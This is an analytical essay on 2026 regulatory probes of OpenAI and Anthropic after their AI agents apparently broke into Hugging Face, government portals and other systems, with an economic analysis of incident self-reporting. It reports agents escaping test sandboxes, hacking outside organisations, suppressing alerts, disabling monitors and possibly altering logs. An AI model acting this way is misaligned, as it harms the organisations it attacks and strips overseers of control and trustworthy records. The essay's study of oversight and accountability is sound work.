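OpenAI may withhold documents covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers and material prepared for a lawsuit. But it has to list each document it withholds, with the author, recipients, date and general subject, so that the state can challenge the claim. If only part of a document is privileged, OpenAI can black out that part and send the rest. Alabama's instructions allow no other redactions.

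CrowdStrike examined the attack in support of OpenAI's lawyers, so OpenAI might argue that the firm's analysis is privileged. It could not plausibly claim privilege for the 27 June security alert, because an ordinary business record doesn't become privileged when a lawyer reads it later.

Several of Alabama's requests cover matters that METR and Redwood could not examine. Alabama asked for everything relating to OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the July intrusion, which should include what staff wrote about the warnings they missed. It also asked for documents on any other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no start date. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a full response would have revealed it to Alabama, possibly before Services Australia heard of it.

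### Why investigators ask for marketing material

Alabama's subpoena refers to an OpenAI blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026". The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that lawyers specify a date like this when they expect a page to change. Exact wording matters in a consumer-protection case because the investigator compares what the company told the public with its own records.

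Under federal law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a developer states on its website in June that it monitors all its agents during testing, but an internal spreadsheet from May shows that the monitor covers 40% of test runs. Partial monitoring may be legal, but the website and the spreadsheet together could be evidence of deception. If the spreadsheet dates from August, the case is weaker, because the claim may have been true in June.

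Like the European Commission, the FTC does not have to prove intent, so a company could lose a case over a claim about its monitoring that it believed but never checked.

The FTC can also pursue unfair practices, meaning those that cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data. An AI developer that tested a dangerous model in an insecure sandbox might face a similar argument, though the FTC would have to connect the harm to consumers, which is difficult when the main victim was another AI company.

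Both approaches leave gaps. If a company makes few public claims, the FTC has little to contradict, and a false answer given privately to a regulator might not have misled any consumer.

### The FTC's demands of 14 October

The FTC sent its civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on Wednesday 14 October, and a spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News. The CBS article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes an inquiry, begun in the summer, into possible consumer-protection violations. Most of the detail comes from Axios, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Axios reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

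In January 2024 the FTC had already ordered both companies, along with Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, to answer questions about investments and partnerships within 45 days. Those orders were also compulsory, but the agency issued them under its power to study markets. Such studies generally lead to a published report and can take years (Claims Journal, 2025). A civil investigative demand is used to investigate possible violations, and the results can be used directly in a lawsuit.

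According to Axios' source, the FTC also plans to take testimony from top executives at both companies. CBS News writes that the agency could compel them to testify "before Congress", but the FTC's own power is to take sworn testimony for its investigation. This would probably be more useful than a hearing. When Jason Kwon of OpenAI appeared before the Australian committee, its members had no practical way to obtain the company's internal messages. FTC lawyers could show a witness a dated message, ask who else had read it, and question the witness for hours.

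The FTC intends to send demands to third parties later. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* calls them AI companies and CBS News calls them organisations, but neither names any. METR would be an obvious candidate, because it has a fuller, private version of its report on the Hugging Face attack and an agreement with Anthropic. The testing contractor Irregular would be another.

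Records from an outside tester would help the FTC check whether a developer's answer is complete. But companies give METR access voluntarily, and they may show it less if they expect a regulator to collect its notes. The FTC could reduce this risk by asking the developers for the same records first and going to METR only where their answers looked incomplete.

The News International reports that in September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. In October he also became one of the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is partly meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The two roles may conflict, although the FTC sent the demands ten days after President Trump announced the task force. The FTC has not published any findings from the inquiry.

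### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had unusual influence over OpenAI even before the Hugging Face attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he was one of the officials who approved the company's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. When he opened a formal investigation of the attack in early September, he could therefore compare OpenAI's conduct with written promises it had already made.

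California Attorney General Bonta served the subpoena at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company looked forward to providing information.

The state sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, and none of its allegations has been tested. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI assured the public it used robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, but ignored its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. A deception case depends on this kind of comparison between public claims and internal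 conduct.

The lawsuit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither claim is made under SB 53, so California can argue that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring without having to show that the attack was a critical safety incident, which the state's own emergency agency had denied.

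The state's most serious complaint about the investigation is that OpenAI "thwarted" it. In the state's telling, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas (the complaint uses the plural) with three kinds of material:

- a "smattering" of information that was already public
- blog posts that the state calls self-serving
- redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, with high-level descriptions of selected incidents

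If this is accurate, the state received hardly any internal records in the seven weeks between the announced subpoena and the lawsuit. Messages to outsiders can show what OpenAI told its victims, but not what staff knew when they wrote them. The state also objects to the redactions, though it is not publicly known whether OpenAI made them on grounds of privilege.

Seven weeks is not long for a large company to search its files, and disputes about scope are routine. The state could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but the press reports of the case do not mention that it did. Suing gives the state stronger tools, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) interviews Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor,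 who thinks this process might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also mentions an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. The article gives no examples and no specific response from OpenAI, so the allegation is hard to assess. The complaint's introduction quotes current and former employees who warned of "irreversible loss of control". Some people therefore did speak up, but others may have felt unable to.

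Investigators could learn more from staff than from almost any document, since an engineer can tell them which log to ask for. Alabama asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The state could use the list to decide whom to interview. But OpenAI would have to compile it, and employees who knew this might hesitate to put further concerns in writing. A confidential channel to the attorney general avoids this problem, and Bonta has invited anyone with relevant information to contact his office.

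### What the figure of 80 means

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents "over 80 times during testing". Other versions differ slightly. The Vanguard USA reports that Bonta's office also spoke of "at least 80 cyber incidents", and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* quotes Bonta as referring to "80 known incidents".

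The difference between "over 80" and "at least 80" hardly matters, but a loss of control is not necessarily a cyber incident. For example, an agent that gets onto the internet against instructions and reads a public web page has escaped its developer's control without breaking into anything. IBTimes UK stresses that the figure covers cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's original wording is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the state chose the words "lost control".

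The number is also hard to compare with others from the same months. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, which is consistent with about 80 incidents if some incidents affected several organisations. September's count of tens of thousands of problematic actions across the industry was much looser. None of these figures measures how many incidents OpenAI has yet to find.

Even so, the admission is one of the most informative answers a US authority is known to have obtained. NPR reports that the figure is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), a local news report from Focal News, cites the lawsuit in putting the number of publicly disclosed incidents at 28. If that is right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents.

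28 / 80 = 0.35

Ten days before California sued, the European AI Office asked OpenAI how many incidents it had had. If OpenAI gave the two authorities different totals, each could ask it to explain the difference. They would first need to compare the definitions and dates used for each total, since OpenAI was still searching its records.

The state's account needs checking too. The state says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's August report, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led staff to the connection with the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the attack publicly a few days earlier, so the state's lawyers may have shortened the story. If OpenAI gave the state a different version, somebody should find out why.

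The complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If this refers to the Medicare portal, it seems overstated, because Australian officials said the portal held only aggregated figures. A complaint is written to win a case, so it deserves roughly the same caution as a company's account of itself.

### OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit

OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow, the company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement to the Associated Press, Pusateri said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour. He cited publishing detailed technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework to identify when agents depart from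 the company's instructions or goals (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI has notified the affected organisations.

Much of this is true on the public record. OpenAI published an embarrassing account of its missed warnings, let METR and Redwood examine the attack, and asked California for a stronger law. It also gave the state the figure of 80, which a company determined to hide the scale of the problem would hardly have volunteered. (The state may have had to press for it.)

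Both sides could be describing the same events accurately. A company can brief officials several times and still leave their written questions unanswered, and the attorney general wants details of every incident the company knows about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office considers the scope of the problem unknown because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions". A court could settle this fairly easily by comparing the questions with the replies.

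OpenAI's claim about severity is harder to test. California points to the Medicare breach in response, but the agent there apparently did far less than the hundreds that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's comparison is also a judgement, based on records that the state says it has not seen.

Pusateri also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He has a point, because Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, in one case months before the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But a court deciding whether OpenAI misled the public would look at whether OpenAI's own claims were true, which does not depend on its competitors' failures.

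The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would total $400,000.

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

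A court could reach a much larger total by counting each misleading statement, or each person who received one. Either way, an order about monitoring or testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the amount.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that publishing less is safer. California could best respond by treating candour as a reason for leniency, as federal prosecutors did with Cruise.

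According to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter the following Sunday. No court had ruled on them by late November.

### The White House makes reporting "not optional"

The White House acted more quickly. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying the government and repairing the harm were a critical national security duty and "not optional". RMF24 reports that the task force said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, and expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic.

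UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the task force did not explain how it would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that disobeyed. A developer that found a suspicious transcript on 10 October would have known it had to report quickly, but not which events counted, which office to tell or how many hours it had. A task force's statement also does not create a legal duty as a law or regulation does.

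Clayton has since described the missing procedure as a priority. In an interview on 17 October, he said that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack. According to MeriTalk, the task force was then still considering mandatory reporting requirements, eight days after it had called reporting "not optional". Trump gave the task force 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations, so they are due by 1 February 2027.

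The statement may still have some effect, because AI companies want the government's goodwill and contracts and would dislike a public rebuke from the director of national intelligence. But a company that stays silent about an incident risks little under the statement unless someone else discovers the incident.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is equally informal. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a one-page document that commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* adds that the companies promised to work to stop their systems from hacking other systems or accessing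 them in unintended ways. Trump called the standards "morally binding", but the accord has no legal penalty of its own.

The FTC might be able to supply one. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the accord, and the agency can compare their public promise of outside audits with internal records. If a company told customers that an independent firm had audited its models when none had, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even though the accord is voluntary. It would have a harder case against a company that commissioned a superficial audit, because the one-page accord leaves a lot of room to argue about what an audit has to include.

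## How competition and penalties change what companies report

When an engineer finds an alarming transcript, a company that has signed an accord like this must still choose whether to report the incident and accept the consequences, or say nothing and hope that nobody else finds out. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1990s, often with polluters in mind. Their basic model has only three inputs: what the company loses by reporting, the chance of discovery and the penalty for concealment.

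### When reporting pays

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes an authority that examines each person with probability p to see whether they have done something harmful, and fines those it catches an amount s. Anyone who confesses before being examined pays r instead and avoids the examination. A person who thinks only about money will confess if r is no larger than ps, the average fine they can expect if they stay silent.

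r ≤ p × s

If the authority sets r equal to p × s, it deters as many people as before and does less work. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 firms have broken a rule and the authority examines one firm in ten. Without confessions, it carries out 100 examinations. If the 200 guilty firms confess, it examines one in ten of the other 800, or 80. Malik (1993) independently studied self-reporting by polluters and found a similar saving, but also found that the authority has to collect penalties more often.

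The authority can't give up examinations altogether. If p falls to zero, silence costs nothing and nobody has a reason to confess.

For an AI developer, the main cost of reporting an incident is probably delay. The regulator may ask the company to stop a test or postpone a release while its rivals carry on. Suppose the delay would cost $200 million and the developer has a turnover of $40 billion. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion.

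200 / 1,200 = 1/6

Reporting pays only if the developer thinks the chance of discovery is greater than one in six.

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Reporting would cost the developer $200 million, so the fine would not persuade it to report even if discovery were certain. With a one-in-six chance of discovery, the fine alone justifies a report only if reporting costs less than about $167,000, which a large company could easily spend on lawyers.

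These calculations leave out two things. A regulator that discovers a hidden incident may impose the delay as well as the fine, which makes hiding the incident more expensive. Fines also rarely reach the maximum. Facebook's fine in 2017 was about 40% of the maximum, and the same percentage of $1.2 billion would be $480 million.

| What the developer loses if someone finds out | Chance of discovery above which reporting pays |
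|---|---|
| $1.2 billion fine | 17% |
| $1.2 billion fine and the $200 million delay | 14% |
| $480 million fine | 42% |
| $1 million fine | None |
| $1 million fine and the $200 million delay | 99.5% |

Kaplow and Shavell think that authorities often give too small a discount for confessing. In their model, someone who confesses when the chance of getting caught is one in ten should pay no more than a tenth of the full fine. But a discount might not be enough to make the AI developer report. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, silence costs it $120 million on average, while the delay from reporting costs $200 million, so even a complete amnesty from fines would not make reporting the cheaper choice. The regulator would have to make discovery more likely or the delay cheaper, perhaps by letting unaffected work continue.

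The right discount also depends on how much the authority already knows. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large one to a person who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one once they have a lot. By that logic, OpenAI deserved more credit for telling Australia about the Medicare breach, which nobody was looking for, than for telling Hugging Face about the July attack, when Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server. (The model has no discount for waiting 29 days.)

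### Incidents that only the developer can see

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons people stay silent in practice. The penalty discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the risk, or not realise what they have done, like a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is on a list of toxic substances. And some know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught.

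AI developers had the second problem for much of 2026, because they didn't know what their agents had done. The third is harder to solve. An agent that breaks into another company leaves traces on that company's servers, but one that deceives the engineer supervising it leaves traces only in the developer's logs. If the developer expects a 50% chance of discovery for the break-in and 2% for the deception, and the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, the expected fine for staying silent is $600 million for the break-in and $24 million for the deception. The developer would report the break-in and keep quiet about the deception. A regulator could then regularly receive truthful reports and wrongly conclude that models mostly misbehave towards outsiders.

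Inspections also deter less if they can miss incidents. If a regulator examines one developer in three, and its reviewers overlook half of the incidents in the logs, the chance of discovering any given incident is one in six. Anthropic's retrospective monitor would probably have missed one of the company's real breaches, so a regulator that relied on similar tools might deter very little.

### Reading silence as bad news

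A regulator could try to draw conclusions from a company's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods should end up disclosing it, even if it is mediocre. The same argument applies to companies deciding whether to disclose incidents.

Suppose five developers have had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 incidents. Each knows its own number and can prove it. If they all stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 20, for each. The developers with 0 and 10 incidents can improve their reputation by disclosing, so they do. The average among the other three is 30, so the developer with 20 discloses as well. That leaves two, with an average of 35, so the one with 30 discloses. Only the developer with 40 stays silent, and the regulator can infer from its silence that it had the most incidents.

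This depends on the regulator knowing that each company has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process stops early if some companies may be silent because they have no information to disclose. If five more developers have the same numbers of incidents but have not searched their logs, the average among all ten is still 20. The informed developers with 0 and 10 incidents disclose, which raises the average among the silent to 23.75. The informed developer with 20 then discloses too, and the process stops there.

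(30 + 40 + 100) / 7 ≈ 24.3

The regulator now assumes that each silent developer has had about 24 incidents. The two developers that know they have had 30 and 40 incidents will stay silent, because the regulator can't tell them apart from the five that never looked for any.

AI regulators were roughly in this position in 2026. The EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company that does know can therefore claim that it doesn't. The 1981 argument also assumes that good companies can prove they are good. To do that, a developer with no incidents would have to show that its search for them was complete, but Anthropic's first search missed a breach despite covering 141,006 runs.

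### How a duty to report can discourage searching

Making disclosure compulsory, the obvious remedy, can reduce the amount of information that companies collect. A company that must publish whatever it finds has more to fear from running a test than one that can keep bad results to itself, so it may choose not to run the test. Steven Shavell analysed this problem for buyers and sellers in 1994, and again with Mitchell Polinsky for product risks in 2012.

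Suppose a search of old logs costs a developer $10 million and is worth $25 million because the developer can fix the faults it finds. The search has a 30% chance of turning up an incident that would cost $200 million to report. The developer gains $15 million by searching if reporting is voluntary, but loses $45 million on average if reporting is compulsory.

25 − 10 − (0.3 × 200) = −45

It would then search only if it expected to lose more than $45 million by not searching. A regulator can create that expectation by punishing companies that carelessly fail to find problems, as well as those that conceal them. The AI Act's fines for negligence do this to some extent, as would Australia's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm.

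Polinsky and Shavell found that the problem disappears in their model if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, even when they were careful, because staying ignorant then gains them nothing. Such a rule would help with break-ins, where a victim can claim for losses. But it would do little for near-misses, which a regulator would very much want to hear about, because there is nobody to compensate.

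The huge log searches by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were voluntary, at least under US law. That fits the theory, but both companies started after the attack on Hugging Face became public, when they would have found it hard to defend not looking. Nobody knows whether they would have searched as thoroughly under a strict duty to report everything.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on AI developers' reports, so the best evidence on how incentives change reporting comes from pollution audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside firm to audit them every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but factories reported paying only about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

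Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a sample of 473 plants. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
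- Staff from engineering colleges carried out back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of something already reported, made to catch false reports. The visits were unannounced, and half of them took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

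Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had chosen figures just under the limit rather than very low ones: 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

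The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not say how much each one contributed, but they found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the audit readings for particles were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

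An AI developer creates the same conflict of interest when it chooses and pays its own auditor, as the signatories of the White House accord presumably will. Outside testers have a similar conflict, since Irregular depends on developers for business and METR depends on them for access. The cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that if a developer classifies many incidents as only slightly too minor to report, a regulator should probably reread those first.

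Back-checks, which repeat an earlier measurement, are harder to do for AI incidents. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later with a new instrument, but an agent attacks a particular server only once, so a second reviewer has to read the same logs as the first. The developer holds those logs, and the agents may have altered them. Rerunning the model can help, though Anthropic found that its research model behaved differently in most reruns of one incident.

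Gujarat's regulator also had a record of punishing violations. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Auditors and factories knew that an honest report could have consequences, which is probably why the factories cleaned up. If an AI regulator never acts on the reports it receives, making them more accurate might change very little.

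### Emissions tests in New York

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of competition between auditors. A study of car inspections comes closer. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that pollute too much. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages earn far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test.

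*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests carried out at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010, and counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, and by slightly more once the researchers allowed for the cars' age, mileage and model.

0.07 / 7 = 0.01

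So each extra competitor let through about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed.

The number of rivals wasn't random, and garages in busy areas might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should not matter. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Competition also had almost no effect on cars from 2001 onwards, which faced stricter test rules that made cheating harder. The effect was about four times as strong among new businesses as among established ones. These comparisons make it hard to explain the result unless garages were cheating.

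The effect per competitor was small, but it occurred despite state checks. In 2010 New York inspected every facility at least once, carried out nearly 7,000 audits in all, and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

Competition does not always have this effect. A study summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) found that competition deterred corporate misconduct, and that firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had fewer injuries. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms need not produce misconduct, for example if they respond to new rivals by specialising.

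These findings are compatible if the effect of competition depends on who benefits from the misconduct. New York's drivers wanted their cars to pass, so an honest garage lost customers. Few people choose a product because its maker injures workers. Like those drivers, an AI developer looking for an outside tester might prefer a lenient one. But a customer such as a bank that uses the developer's AI agent gains nothing when the developer hides the agent's break-ins. Competition between testers therefore seems to threaten honest reports more directly than competition between developers, which affects them mainly through the cost of delay.

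### Air monitors in China

If people slant their reports, a government can try to collect the information without them. China used to get its air quality figures from local officials, whose superiors judged them partly on the results. The government then installed automated monitors that sent readings without going through local officials.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution before and after the switch to automated monitoring, which happened on different days in different cities. Starting a new monitor does not change the actual pollution, so a sudden jump in the reported figure that day points to earlier under-reporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, the old figures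 had shown only about three quarters of the true level.

1 / 1.35 ≈ 0.74

Greenstone and colleagues found that the gap was larger in poorer and more polluted cities, so the figures were least reliable where people most needed them. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

According to *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), local governments then responded to the monitors by concentrating on the areas around them, where pollution fell by 3.2% relative to places farther away. The reduction was real, but people who lived far from a monitor benefited less.

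Some officials tampered with the air monitors. In the city of Linfen in 2018, people blocked air inlets and sprayed water on sensors, which lowered the readings by 30–50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including staff of the private company that ran the monitors. The central government had brought in six such companies in late 2016 to run about 1,500 stations because it didn't trust local governments to run them.

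Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments responded by buying significantly more from whichever company was monitoring them. After these purchases, ground readings fell while satellite measurements stayed the same. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of Strategic Capture of Monitors*, reports the researchers' estimate that this undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvements in the affected cities.

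Yang has some doubts about this. The satellite data cover squares of about 10 kilometres, so they would miss a factory that moved a few kilometres away from a monitor. A city might also have innocent reasons to hire a company that already ran stations nearby. Even if the collusion is real, officials who once altered readings for free now have to award a contract to get the same result. I find that last point fairly persuasive, because a check that makes lying more expensive is worth having even if some officials still lie.

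Missing readings can mislead, just as false ones can. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined more than 1,300 monitors in the United States, where local governments measure their own compliance. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer readings on days with pollution alerts. They also found clusters of monitors with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Even if all the remaining readings were accurate, these gaps could have made the air look cleaner than it was.

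A regulator could check an AI developer's logs for the same pattern, with records missing more often when an agent is doing something risky. Automatic reporting could also work for narrow questions, such as whether a sealed test environment has connected to the internet. It would be much less useful for unexpected behaviour in general, because a PM10 monitor measures one known quantity, whereas nobody can list everything an agent might do. An AI agent may also be able to disable its monitor itself, as OpenAI disclosed in October, whereas Chinese officials had to send someone out with a hose to interfere with a sensor.

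Developers may also concentrate on whatever regulators are watching. In August 2026 Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity tests after the July breaches, while another of its tests kept sending visa applications to the State Department. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this to impress anyone, but the result resembles what would happen if a developer fixed only the problems regulators were watching.

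### Pressure from rival developers

In the example, almost all of the $200 million loss from the delay comes from competition. A developer without rivals would mostly make the same sales later, but one with rivals loses some customers for good. In an interview reported by cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site, Virkkunen said that some AI companies were under pressure and that there was a clear danger they would sell products they had not tested enough.

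The companies have acknowledged this pressure in their safety policies. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The framework requires OpenAI to announce any such change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

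Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, which said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic went further when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

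The argument for the clauses is reasonable. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. But each company has to judge its rivals' safeguards mostly from what those rivals publish. If two companies wrongly suspect each other of cutting corners, both may lower their standards.

Such clauses also make self-certification less informative. A developer can lower its safeguards and still truthfully certify that it follows its safety policy, as long as the policy allows this. SB 53 would require the developer to publish a material change to the policy, but that requirement might not cover a decision made under an existing clause.

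There is some evidence that competition has shortened testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, compared with months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

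Both reports relied heavily on unnamed people and are old by the standards of this industry. Automation might also explain part of the reduction in testing time, because a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team a week. Still, a tester who needs two months to discover an ability will not find it in a few days. Shorter tests give the developer less to report, and it can then truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

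Companies sometimes slow their own work despite competition. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and cut off internet access in October. No regulator had ordered either step, and both must have slowed its work.

### Why developers report anyway

If SB 53's fine were the only incentive to report, the developer in the example would do best never to report. But OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many incidents that no law clearly required them to disclose, so the fine can't be their main consideration.

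Concern for reputation is probably a large part of why companies report incidents. A company caught hiding one may lose customers, staff and government contracts. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the total loss would have to be $2 billion for the expected loss to be $200 million.

200 / 0.1 = 2,000

That is 5% of a year's sales for the developer with a turnover of $40 billion, which seems possible after a serious scandal. But reporting can damage a company's reputation too, because the public may not distinguish between a company that admits a problem and one that has more problems than its rivals. Admitting a problem is therefore easier once another company has done so. Anthropic gave good advice when it urged other laboratories in July to search their records, and it also stood to look less unusual if they found something.

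Some disclosures may help to sell the product, because a model that breaks into a well-defended company is evidently capable. Virkkunen suggested that the industry's warnings about human extinction could be part of its marketing, and added that a company that believes its system is very dangerous should not sell it. Marketing is a more plausible motive for disclosing dramatic break-ins than for disclosing the incidents with visa forms or a false tip to the police, which made the models look foolish.

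**Liability** gives companies a reason to tell victims quickly. A victim who knows about a stolen password can change it, which reduces the damage the developer has to pay for. Kaplow and Shavell make the same point about toxic spills, which are easier to contain if the polluter reports them early. Candour may also bring leniency later, as it did for Cruise. But victims' lawyers can quote the report in court, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own disclosures. Whether reporting helps the company overall depends on whether the victim would have found out anyway. Liability gives a company almost no reason to report an incident with no outside victim.

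Common rules can make reporting cheaper, because a company that reports loses less ground when its rivals must report similar incidents and accept similar delays. Suppose this cuts the cost of the delay from $200 million to $50 million. With the AI Act's maximum fine, reporting would then cost less than the expected penalty if the chance of discovery were above about 4%, instead of 17%.

50 / 1,200 ≈ 0.042

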